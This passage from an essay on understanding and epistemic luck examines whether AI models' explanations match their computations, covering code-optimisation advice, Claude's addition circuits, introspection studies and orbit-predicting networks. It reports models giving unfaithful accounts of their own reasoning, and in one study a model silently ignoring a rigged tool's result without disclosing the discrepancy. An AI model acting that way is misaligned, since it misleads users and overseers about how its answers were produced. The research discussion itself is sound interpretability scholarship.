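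The first answer is right about where the premise comes from, but the second leaves out a common case, in which a constraint leaves a few mechanisms open and researchers use the data to choose between them. Suppose doctors know that a disease clouds the lungs but not whether it begins at the edges or in the middle. They train one network on only the edges of early-stage images and another on only the middle. If only the first predicts well, they have learned something they didn't build in. Similarly, the burn pattern in Fiona's house was evidence against arson.

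Oh and Jin could accept this, because the doctors still relied on outside knowledge to narrow the possibilities. A scientist who knows why the constraint is justified isn't lucky to be right about where the disease begins, but one who downloads the finished network without knowing any of this is like the reader who happened to pick up the expert's book on the Comanche.

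## Language models whose answers and explanations come apart

The scientists who studied the X-ray networks needed separate software to find out what the networks relied on. A large language model, a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a text continues, can write an explanation itself. People ask these models to explain both things in the world, such as why a program runs slowly, and the models' own workings, such as how a model arrived at an answer.

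A single sentence can explain both something in the world and the speaker's own reasons. Suppose a doctor says she prescribed an antibiotic for a cough because it will kill the bacteria. If the patient has a virus, she is wrong about the cough but right about her reasons. If he has a bacterial infection but she prescribed the drug only because he insisted, she is right about the cough but wrong about her reasons. A language model's explanation can likewise be checked against the world or against what the model computes. The second check tests the explanation's faithfulness.

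### Faster code for the wrong reason

Chacón Sartori (2026) tested language models' explanations of the world in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*. The main model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 as a check. In each of ten rounds, the model received measurements of a system, wrote a hypothesis about what was limiting it, chose a change from a fixed list, and received the results.

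In one task, the model tried to speed up ten small programs by choosing among 12 instructions to the compiler, the software that turns a program's text into machine code. It received only a few rough measurements of hardware activity. In the other task, it chose among 24 ways to adjust the training of a small image-recognition network and had direct access to the network's errors. An action succeeded if it improved the result. An explanation succeeded if the measurement cited in it changed as the model had predicted.

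| Task | Successful actions | Successful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up programs | 72% | 41% |
| Adjusting a network's training | 60% | 90% |

Chacón Sartori thinks the pattern reversed because of how much the model could observe. The model relied on rules of thumb from its training text when it could observe little, and these often worked even when its explanation was wrong. When it could observe a lot, it could identify the problem more easily than the remedy. But the tasks also differed in the number of options and in how reliable the rules of thumb were, so the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

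The scores are also imprecise, because a measurement can change for reasons unrelated to the explanation and a real effect can be too small to show up. Chacón Sartori puts the resulting uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. A further test on the programs varied how many earlier rounds the model could see. The average success rate of the model's actions never exceeded 33.3%, far below 72%. Letting the models reason for longer reduced the rate of mismatches between action and explanation from 50% to 20%, but it didn't make the programs any faster.

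The clearest mismatch came from jacobi-2d, a program that repeatedly averages neighbouring points on a grid. The model recommended vectorisation, which makes the processor handle several numbers at once, and explained that this would reduce cache misses. A cache miss happens when the data the processor needs isn't in its small, fast memory, so the processor has to wait. The program ran up to 1.27% faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed between 22.17% and 22.18%, so the speed-up must have had some other cause. Chacón Sartori suspects that the processor was fetching data earlier or running more instructions at once, but the experiment measured neither.

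### Where the luck is

Chacón Sartori describes this as epistemic luck in Pritchard's sense and compares it to Gettier's cases. The paper also uses the philosopher Ernest Sosa's distinction between accurate performances, which succeed, and apt ones, which succeed because of the performer's competence. According to Chacón Sartori, the model's advice was accurate but not apt.

An engineer who accepts everything the model wrote believes that vectorisation will speed up the program and that it will do so by reducing cache misses. The first belief is true, but her reason for it is bad, so it resembles Smith's belief about the coins. The second belief is false, so she doesn't understand why the program got faster. Even Kvanvig, who requires the explanation to be true, would agree. Although the success is lucky, this isn't a case of lucky understanding.

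Whether the success was lucky is also debatable. Many cooks sear meat in the false belief that it seals in the juices. Searing does improve the flavour, though, and a good cook who sears a steak well succeeds through skill despite having the wrong theory. Sosa's test depends on where the success came from, not on whether the performer can explain it. If the model's advice worked because its training text contained sound rules of thumb, as Chacón Sartori suggests, the success may have come from a similar competence and been lucky only in relation to the reason the model gave.

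The network-training task produced the opposite mismatch. In one round, the model's diagnosis was that switching to a different training method had made training unstable. The measurements supported this, because the gradients, which determine how much the network changes at each step, had become much larger. The model capped them, and the network's error on held-out images then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

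Chacón Sartori concludes that understanding requires a basing relation, in which the agent acts *because of* its explanation, and that language models lack this relation. This example doesn't show that they lack it. Capping gradients is a natural response when they have become too large, so the model may well have acted on its diagnosis even though the fix didn't work. Its failure doesn't rule out understanding, since a doctor can understand a disease she can't cure. Researchers can't tell from success rates whether an action depended on an explanation. They would have to change the explanation and see whether the action changes too.

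### How a model added 36 and 59

Addition is useful for studying explanations of the second kind because the schoolbook method is familiar and researchers can look for its steps inside a model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how an earlier model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, added 36 and 59. They divided its internal activity into features, patterns that respond to recognisable properties such as "a number ending in 9", and estimated how strongly each feature influenced the others.

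They found two parallel routes. One estimated the size of the answer, where features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. The other found the last digit, where a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for a sum ending in 5. Neither route is enough alone, because a sum near 92 could be 91 or 94, and a sum ending in 5 could be 85 or 105. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

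When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the schoolbook method. It wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The arithmetic is correct, but most of these steps don't match the ones the researchers found in the model.

| Step in the model's description | Is the arithmetic right? | Did the model do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Add 6 and 9 to get 15 | Yes | Partly: it combined 6 and 9, but only to get a last digit of 5 |
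| Carry the 1 | Yes | The researchers found no such step |
| Add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9 | Yes | The researchers found no such step; it estimated the whole sum instead |
| The answer is 95 | Yes | Yes |

The researchers also traced how the model got its answer in the conversation where they asked for the explanation, and found that it used the same features, so it hadn't switched to carrying. They also tested the last-digit feature while the model was completing a journal citation. There the model had to work out the year, 1995, from the volume number, 36, which amounts to adding 36 to 1959. When they replaced the feature for 6 plus 9 with one for 9 plus 9, the model's answer changed to 1998, as it should if the feature supplies the last digit. Their method captures only part of what a model computes, so it could have missed a carrying step, but the steps they found are enough to explain the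 answer.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to describe adding in different ways. Training adjusted the model's internal pathways until they produced good answers. The model learned to describe addition by imitating descriptions people had written, and nothing in training required its descriptions to match how it adds.

Someone who reads the model's description can come to understand why 36 and 59 make 95, since it explains the sum correctly. She doesn't thereby understand why the model answered 95, because the description is largely false as an explanation of how the model reached that answer.

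Suppose that another model does carry the 1, but gives the schoolbook description only because that description appears so often in its training text. Its description of itself would be true, but carrying the 1 would not have influenced it, and the model would have written the same thing if it had added the way Haiku does. That would be intervening luck, as when Albert's hallucination happens to match what his dog is doing.

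### Newer models

It is hard to establish that a real model is in this position. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied successive versions of Olmo 3, a model whose developers published its intermediate training stages. Simple classifiers could read the carries from the model's internal activity. To test whether the model used them, Dalton tried to switch a carry between 0 and 1 in sums where this should have changed exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the expected answer in 1 of 64 cases for an early version and 8 of 64 for the final one. A second method never produced it. Either Olmo doesn't use carries in this way, or the methods altered the wrong parts of its activity.

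The steps a model writes before it answers, such as carrying in a sum, can be part of how it reaches the answer, unlike a description written afterwards. Dalton let the models work through sums in writing and then blocked them from using particular steps. In the final version, blocking steps that involved carrying affected what came next more than blocking randomly chosen steps did. The final version's written work also helped earlier versions get more answers right.

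In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) asked a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, to solve an arithmetic problem with a code-running tool. The answer was 491, but they had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. It had worked out the answer internally while processing the question, and it drew on that result more strongly than on the tool's. A user would naturally but wrongly assume that the correct answer came from the tool.

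Researchers disagree about whether models can report on their internal states. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) presents evidence that they sometimes can. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel reply in *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) that such successes may come from detecting that something is unusual. Four models they tested often mistook an odd prompt for tampering with their internal activity. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026), Ferrara asked eight models whether their computation had been altered. None did better than guessing, even though simple classifiers could detect the alterations in the two models where Ferrara tried them. Success can also depend on where the alteration is made. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), Rubin, Timmel and colleagues altered a model's processing of one of nine sentences. The model picked out the right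 sentence 89.6% of the time when the alteration was in its first layer, but only 37.7% of the time when it was six layers later.

The experiment in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (Tang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) bears most directly on luck. The researchers trained models to report the values of signals inside them, such as the activity of a single artificial neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when the researchers replaced a signal's value while the model was running, the reports often didn't match the new value, especially for signals in later layers. The models had been relying on something that usually accompanies the signal instead of the signal itself. Tang and colleagues call this causal bypass, and they largely removed it by including replaced values in the training.

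A report of this kind resembles intervening luck because the signal didn't produce it, but it needn't be true by accident, since the report and the signal can share a cause in the text the model is processing. People can likewise know from a falling barometer that a storm is coming, even though neither causes the other, because low pressure causes both. Someone who thinks that understanding needs a connection to the mechanism therefore has to say whether a shared cause is enough. The experiment doesn't test understanding-why directly, since the value of a signal is a fact, not an explanation.

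### A true explanation from training text

The explanation in the jacobi-2d case is false, and Haiku's description of its addition is largely false, so neither case tests whether understanding can be lucky. Testing this requires a true explanation whose origin is in doubt. Suppose Nadia asks a language model why chopping onions makes her eyes water, and it gives her the same true explanation, about an irritant gas, that Tina heard from a reliable person. The model gives this explanation because its training text contained many similar sentences.

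The case resembles testimony, but Chacón Sartori suggests that models' explanations may be only "pseudo-testimony", which lacks the beliefs that normally justify accepting what a speaker says. This lack of belief may not matter for Nadia's understanding. Lilith's pupils learned why the planet is warming from a teacher who didn't believe it, and the work of climate scientists connected them to the facts. Nadia's explanation similarly traces back to people who studied onions, whereas the book created by lightning didn't come from anyone's research.

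However, the training text also contains the false claim that searing meat seals in the juices. If a model repeats whatever is common, its explanations will be true only where the common explanation is true. Nadia's position therefore depends on why the onion explanation is common. If it spread because chemists established it, she is like someone who has read an expert's book. But if someone made it up and others copied it, she is like the reader whose reporter invented everything, no matter how often it was repeated.

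Explanations of particular events raise a further problem, since nobody who wrote the training text saw the event. Suppose vectorisation does speed up a second program by reducing cache misses. The model gives the same explanation it gave for jacobi-2d, based on the same rule of thumb, and this time the explanation is true. An engineer accepts it without checking the measurements. The reduction in cache misses had no influence on the explanation, which the model would have given even if something else had caused the speed-up.

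The three main views give different verdicts on Nadia and the engineer, if both of them grasp what they have read.

| View | Nadia, if chemists established the explanation | The engineer with the second program |
|---|---|---|
| Internal (Kvanvig) | Understands | Understands |
| Achievement (Pritchard) | Can understand, if she connects the answer with what she already knows | Doesn't understand, because the luck is intervening |
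| Knowledge (the received view) | Understands if she knows, which depends on how reliable the model is on such questions | Neither knows nor understands |

Khalifa would also ask whether Nadia can evaluate the explanation for herself. She can easily do so by checking the cache-miss rate. If it has fallen, she has evidence from the program itself and no longer depends on the rule of thumb having been right this time.

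Whether the model itself understands is a separate question. On Kvanvig's view, that depends only on whether it has true beliefs and anything like a grasp of how they fit together. A model that has stored only the sentence about onions has no such grasp, but one that can also work out that a fan blowing the gas away would help has at least one of the abilities philosophers associate with grasping. On Pritchard's view, a model that merely repeats the sentence owes its success to the people who discovered and recorded the explanation, much as the boy owes his true belief about the fire to his father. On the received view, the model would have to know why onions have this effect, and philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs at all.

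With people, we often take a good explanation as a sign of other abilities, such as predicting what will happen or finding a fault. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that this inference is risky with language models, because a model's output comes from many parallel mechanisms of uneven quality. They propose judging a model's understanding by whether it has sound mechanisms for the task, whether it reliably uses them, and whether those mechanisms control its output. By that standard, Haiku's false description of carrying doesn't show that it fails to understand addition, because different mechanisms may have produced the description and the sum. A perfect explanation of why onions make people cry also wouldn't show that a model understands why they do.

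## The orbit-predicting network and whether internal representations must match the mechanism

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict where a planet would be, but he couldn't say why they moved that way. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a neural network that had learned to predict orbits had also learned the force behind them.

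They simulated ten million solar systems and recorded each one as a sequence of positions at regular intervals. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position without giving it the masses, velocities or forces. On solar systems it hadn't seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet stays where it is. A hundred steps ahead, it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

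### The laws of gravity that came out

In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion follows from its state, which consists of the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities. If the network had organised what it learned around this state, it should apply anything new it learns about one planet to others in a similar state. To test this, Vafa and colleagues made 100 small sets of examples, each labelled with a simple function of the state, and trained a separate copy of the network on each set. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for nearly identical ones.

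The researchers also trained the network further to predict gravitational force. When they gave it 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of solar systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law its predictions followed. They did this for five samples, which they called galaxies. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them.

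| Sample | Law that fitted the network's predictions | Does it mention distance? |
|---|---|---|
| Galaxy 1 | F ∝ (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) | Yes |
| Galaxy 2 | F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 3 | F ∝ cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) | No |
| Galaxy 4 | F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) | Yes |
| Galaxy 5 | F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)) | No |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and no two are alike. A simple method that used the true states to look up the two most similar known cases led to Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was feasible. Vafa and colleagues also tried an easier version, with only two bodies of similar mass in each system and some true forces from every orbit, but the resulting law was still wrong (F ∝ m₁/e^r). They concluded that the network had learned a collection of rules of thumb instead of one general law.

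### Did the test damage the network?

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that further training changes a network's weights and can destroy what researchers are trying to measure. When they repeated the orbit experiment, the extra training made the network discard speed and distance, which change along an orbit, and rely on the constant masses. This would explain why three of the five laws in the table contain only a mass.

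They instead leave the weights unchanged and fit a probe, a simple formula that estimates a physical quantity from the network's internal activity. They used a linear probe, which can only add up weighted signals, so that it couldn't do much of the physics itself. This method recovered the inverse-square law. In their orbit and fluid experiments, estimates from networks with unchanged weights could correlate with the true quantities at above 0.90, while further training could reduce the correlation to about 0.05.

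Vafa and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. A probe can recover many quantities from the same network, but it doesn't show which ones the network uses. One can work out the temperature from the length of a railway track, but the track doesn't use the temperature for anything. So both groups could be right, because the network could contain information about force without using it to learn something new.

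Research on the board game Othello illustrates the difference. As Freeborn (2026) recounts in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves without ever showing it a board. A probe could read the colour of each square from the network's activations with an error rate of about 2%. When the researchers edited this internal board, the network's predicted moves changed to fit the edited position, even if no legal game could have produced it. The network therefore used its internal board to predict moves. But Vafa and colleagues found that similar networks made poor use of the board when they learned new tasks. Networks trained further to draw the board often made mistakes, but the boards they drew still gave the right legal moves.

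### Kepler's network and Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure partly to how Vafa and colleagues had encoded positions. Their encoding divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, with nothing to indicate that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. The network had to learn the layout of space from the data, and learned it only roughly. In its internal codes for the symbols, the points of a circular orbit formed blurred clusters. Errors in the positions of two bodies make it harder to compute the distance between them, and therefore the force.

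Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks exact coordinates and added noise during training so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. The table shows how well linear probes could recover the force and the dimensions of the ellipse, with 1 meaning perfect recovery.

| Positions the network can see | Force | Ellipse | Long-range predictions |
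|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

A network given a hundred positions seemed to fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler would, while one given only two seemed to compute a force, as Newton would. The Keplerian network predicted better, even though it looked less like the mechanism, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

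The result for the Newtonian network needs some caution. Without gravity, a planet would repeat its last displacement exactly. Gravity adds a correction, so for short time steps

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

Anyone who has all three positions can obtain the acceleration by subtraction, whatever method produced the prediction. A probe could therefore find the force in an accurate network that never used it. To check whether the network uses the force, researchers could alter its internal force signal and see whether the predicted position changes accordingly, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello board.

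*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (Christou, Kar and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes between physical quantities that researchers can read out of a network and those that help generate its predictions. The researchers compared two networks that watched two frames of a swinging pendulum and then forecast 400 steps. One repeatedly predicted what the next image would be like. The other learned an energy function and used it to calculate each new step, which reduced the typical error in the pendulum's angle from 0.88 to 0.22 radians. But the researchers found that more accurate readouts of physical quantities don't automatically lead to better long-range forecasts, which helps explain why probes alone can't settle the dispute over the orbit network. The study doesn't show that networks find mechanics by themselves, since the researchers supplied the general form of the equations.

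Studies of larger physics models have found mixed results. *Physics Steering* (2025) reports that in a model called Walrus, internal signals for physical concepts carry over between unrelated physical systems, which suggests that the model learned something general. According to *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026), video models reproduce physical laws to varying degrees without any training aimed at physics. *Do Physics Foundation Models Learn Generalizable Physics?* (2026) tested five model designs under 25 sets of conditions and found that success depended heavily on the conditions. Larger models and more training helped only in some cases.

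### A network that adds like a clock

Researchers have also analyzed a network's internal computations and found a correct general method. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues did this with a small transformer that performs modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, in this case 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12, so five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

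Freeborn trained a similar network on 60% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon gave the right answers for those pairs but failed on the others, as if it had stored a table. Much later in training, its accuracy on the other pairs rose sharply to almost 100%. The rise depended on a penalty for large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Without it, such a network keeps memorising indefinitely.

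Nanda and colleagues found that their network represents numbers as angles and adds them using trigonometry. On a twelve-hour clock, the method would add 9 and 5 as follows.

1. Turn the numbers into angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°.
2. Find their cosines and sines. For 270° these are 0 and −1, and for 150° they are −0.87 and 0.5.
3. Combine them using the identities for the sum of two angles. The cosine of the sum is 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5. The sine of the sum is (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87.
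4. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. These values belong to an angle of 60°, so 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores −1. The answer is 2.

The method never has to subtract 12, because 420° and 60° are the same direction. With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbouring answers are only about 3° apart, so their scores are almost equal. The network therefore uses several circles and multiplies the angles by a different whole number on each. If the multiplier is 41, for example, neighbouring answers are about 131° apart. Adding up the scores from all the circles gives the right answer a much higher total than the others.

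Later in 2023, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different algorithm for the same task. It starts with the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. The midpoint between 9 and 5 lies in the direction of 7, at 210°. Doubling that angle gives 420°, which again points to 2. The midpoint of two opposite numbers, such as 9 and 3, is the centre of the circle and has no direction. The algorithm therefore relies on other circles when the numbers are opposite or nearly opposite. The algorithm a network learns depends on details of its design.

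Both algorithms give the right answers, and neither is a better candidate for the mechanism of modular addition, since a sum has no causes. A person would probably use a third method, subtracting 113 when the total is too large. Unlike a stored table, both algorithms reflect the structure of the problem, in which the numbers form a circle and only the sum matters. Planetary motion does have a cause, so a network can predict the motion correctly without correctly representing its cause.

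### Is reliable prediction enough?

The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* uses the orbit study to argue against settling for reliable predictions alone. The network could predict the movements of points of light, but nobody could use it to send a rocket to the moon. The essay also raises the possibility that a network's internal structure doesn't matter in brain research as long as its predictions are reliable. If those predictions lead to drugs and treatments for seizures, the public will probably be satisfied whether or not anyone understands why they work.

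A defender of prediction could reply that the network didn't predict enough. If we require reliable predictions about rockets, tides and planets of any mass, the orbit network fails without anyone having to look inside it. The reply is reasonable if the aim is to choose a useful model. Requiring more predictions also makes prediction a better guide to structure, because fewer rules of thumb will pass a wider range of tests.

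Predictions alone don't give understanding-why, however wide their range. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a prediction without an explanation to an oracle's prophecy, which people can believe only because of something like the oracle's track record. Someone with a perfect oracle would know where every planet will be and might still have no idea why. If she worked out the inverse-square law from the oracle's answers to many "what if" questions, she would understand why, but her understanding would come from the explanation she had found.

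### Must the structure match the mechanism?

Liu and colleagues call prediction "necessary but not sufficient" for scientific understanding, which they say also requires discovering the mechanisms that generate the data. On this view, the network that computes forces, despite its worse predictions, is closer to understanding the planets than the one that fits ellipses. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network's internal workings contain an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. That explanation would also explain the planets' motion if the network's structure corresponds to what moves them.

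It is hard to say how close the correspondence has to be. If only an exact match counted, no one from Tycho Brahe to Carl Friedrich Gauss would have understood the orbits at all, because even Newton's law is an approximation. Freeborn describes a series of improvements instead of a single threshold. Kepler understood more about the orbits than Brahe, who had recorded them. Newton understood more than Kepler, and Gauss understood more than Newton because he could relate the inverse square to a field spreading out evenly in three dimensions.

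How close the match must be also depends on the question. The ellipse can help explain why Mars appears in a certain part of the sky on a certain night, but it can't explain why the path is an ellipse. Sullivan argues that people can learn from models unlike their targets. If so, a scientist may not need a match inside the network to understand, provided she has some other way of connecting the model to the world.

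### Adequate for the purpose and stably linked

Freeborn defends a less demanding answer. In plain words, his four conditions for a system to understand some property of a target are:

- The system contains an internal model of some aspect of the target that is adequate for the purpose at hand.
- This model systematically tracks the property instead of memorising examples.
- Stable links, which he calls bridge principles, connect parts of the model to parts of the target.
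- The system can use the model to work out at least approximately correct claims about the property.

He explains the difference between tracking and memorising in terms of compression. If L(D) is the length of the shortest plain list of the data, L(H) the length of a hypothesis, and L(D | H) the length of whatever the hypothesis leaves unspecified, then the hypothesis captures a pattern only if

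L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D).

An ellipse and a short list of corrections can describe a thousand positions of Mars in fewer numbers than a list of every position. But compression isn't enough, because a network can compress its data by using a shortcut that works only on that data. Its predictions must also remain correct when irrelevant features change.

The bridge principles include the rules that turn a situation into input and the output into a claim about the world. Freeborn requires these principles to be in place before anyone uses the system and to work automatically, because otherwise an investigator could supply the understanding herself. A probe fitted afterwards can therefore be evidence of what a network contains, but it isn't part of what the network can do.

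Freeborn's orbit example shows how much the links matter. He trained two versions of a network on Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. One learned directly how Mars's position in the sky changes with time. It reproduced the observations and some real regularities, but contained no orbit. He built into the other the assumption that Mars moves in an ellipse around the sun, so it learned only the ellipse's dimensions and timing. It estimated the eccentricity, a measure of how far an orbit departs from a circle, at 0.096 and the period at 687.05 days. The modern values are about 0.093 and 687 days. Freeborn admits that this version contained some of Kepler's insight from the start, but points out that Kepler didn't search through every possible curve either.

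Freeborn concludes that current systems often do understand in this sense, but that their understanding is usually "fractured". It consists of many locally reliable pieces instead of a few general principles, and the systems' internal variables seldom match the natural ones. Training rewards low error, so once a patchwork makes few errors, training puts little pressure on the system to replace it with a single rule. The orbit network fits this description well. On Freeborn's conditions, it probably understands something about where planets will be, but not the force that moves them.

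However, these conditions don't amount to understanding-why. Freeborn deliberately leaves causal mechanisms out of his account and says that meeting his conditions may not be enough for the strongest kinds of scientific understanding. A network could satisfy all four for the position of Mars without containing anything that explains its motion.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz distinguish three levels of understanding and describe the internal evidence for each. A model has conceptual understanding when it forms an internal feature that connects the different appearances of one thing. It understands the state of the world when it connects such features and tracks changes, as the Othello network does with its board. It has principled understanding when it stops relying on separate facts and learns a mechanism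 that unifies them, as the modular-addition network did when it stopped memorising.

### A match by pure chance

These answers are all about what a network contains and what it can do, and none is directly about how it must have come to be that way. A thought experiment that doesn't come from the literature can separate the two issues. Suppose a computer sets a network's weights at random, without any training, and by coincidence they exactly match those of a trained network that computes gravitational force correctly and uses it to predict orbits. The two networks give the same outputs, and any probe or intervention has the same result on both.

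If understanding requires only reliable prediction, or only a match with the mechanism, the chance-made network understands as well as its twin. Freeborn's account is less clear on this case. He wants to exclude predictions that are right by luck, and cites Pritchard for the idea that understanding must be free of environmental luck, although Pritchard argues that it need not be. But the chance-made network is lucky only in having a correct rule. Because it applies that rule, it will be right about the next planet and the one after that, so its predictions aren't lucky in the ordinary way.

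Whether the network meets Freeborn's conditions depends on what makes an internal state represent something, a question he leaves open. On one theory he mentions, a state represents force if it reliably varies with force. Although the network arose by chance, its states would represent force on this theory as soon as someone connected it to data about real planets. On another theory, a state represents only what evolution, learning or training selected it to represent. Nothing selected this network's states, so they wouldn't represent force.

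Kvanvig's view suggests that the network's origin is irrelevant, if a network can understand at all. Grimm would presumably object, as he does to the book that lightning created. But unlike the book, the network is connected to real planets, whose positions influence its predictions. Pritchard could compare the network to a person who has sharp eyesight because of a chance mutation but still sees by her own ability.

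The comparison works better for predictions than for explanations. The position of Mars today influences the network's prediction for next week, just as light from an object influences what the person sees. But gravity had no influence on the rule the network applies. If gravity weakened with the cube of the distance, this network would still use the square. If a scientist extracted the rule and accepted it as the explanation of the planets' motion, her explanation would be true, but gravity would have played no part in producing it. If she had no other evidence, this would be a case of intervening luck.

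She could change this by testing the network on thousands of real orbits before relying on it. If it had failed, she would have thrown it away, so its success would be part of why she accepts the rule. Drawing weights at random and keeping only a network that works is a crude method of training.

### What training adds

Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that training data inherits its structure from the world, and that networks generalise to the extent that they learn or approximate that structure. On this account, the mechanism shapes the network's weights through the training data.

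A network trained on data that obey a law may not learn the law. By Vafa and colleagues' test, theirs didn't learn Newton's. Even if a trained network does match the mechanism, the data may not be the reason. Liu and colleagues trained networks on the same kind of orbits, and whether the networks came to resemble Kepler's account or Newton's depended on how many past positions they were given. The researchers tried two because they knew that in Newton's mechanics the last two positions determine the next. The structure of their Newtonian network therefore came partly from the data and partly from the researchers' knowledge of the law. Someone who had chosen two at random would have obtained the same network partly by luck.

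Researchers could measure what training contributes by simulating planets under an inverse-cube force, training the same type of network on their orbits, and checking whether its internal rule changes to match. If it does, the original network probably had the inverse-square rule because its data came from an inverse-square force. The chance-made network lacks this connection, which resembles the way the faulty wiring influenced what the fire officer told Ernie. The test could not distinguish between two mechanisms that produce the same orbits.

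The connection to real gravity in these experiments was also indirect. Liu and colleagues calculated their orbits from Newton's equation. Vafa and colleagues placed each planet by solving Kepler's equation, which gives its position on an ellipse at a given time. No actual planet influenced the individual positions in either dataset. Gravity influenced them only through the people who worked out its laws and the programmers who applied them, much as it influences a pupil through a good textbook. Freeborn's network, by contrast, learned from Brahe's observations of the real Mars, but its ellipse came from Kepler.
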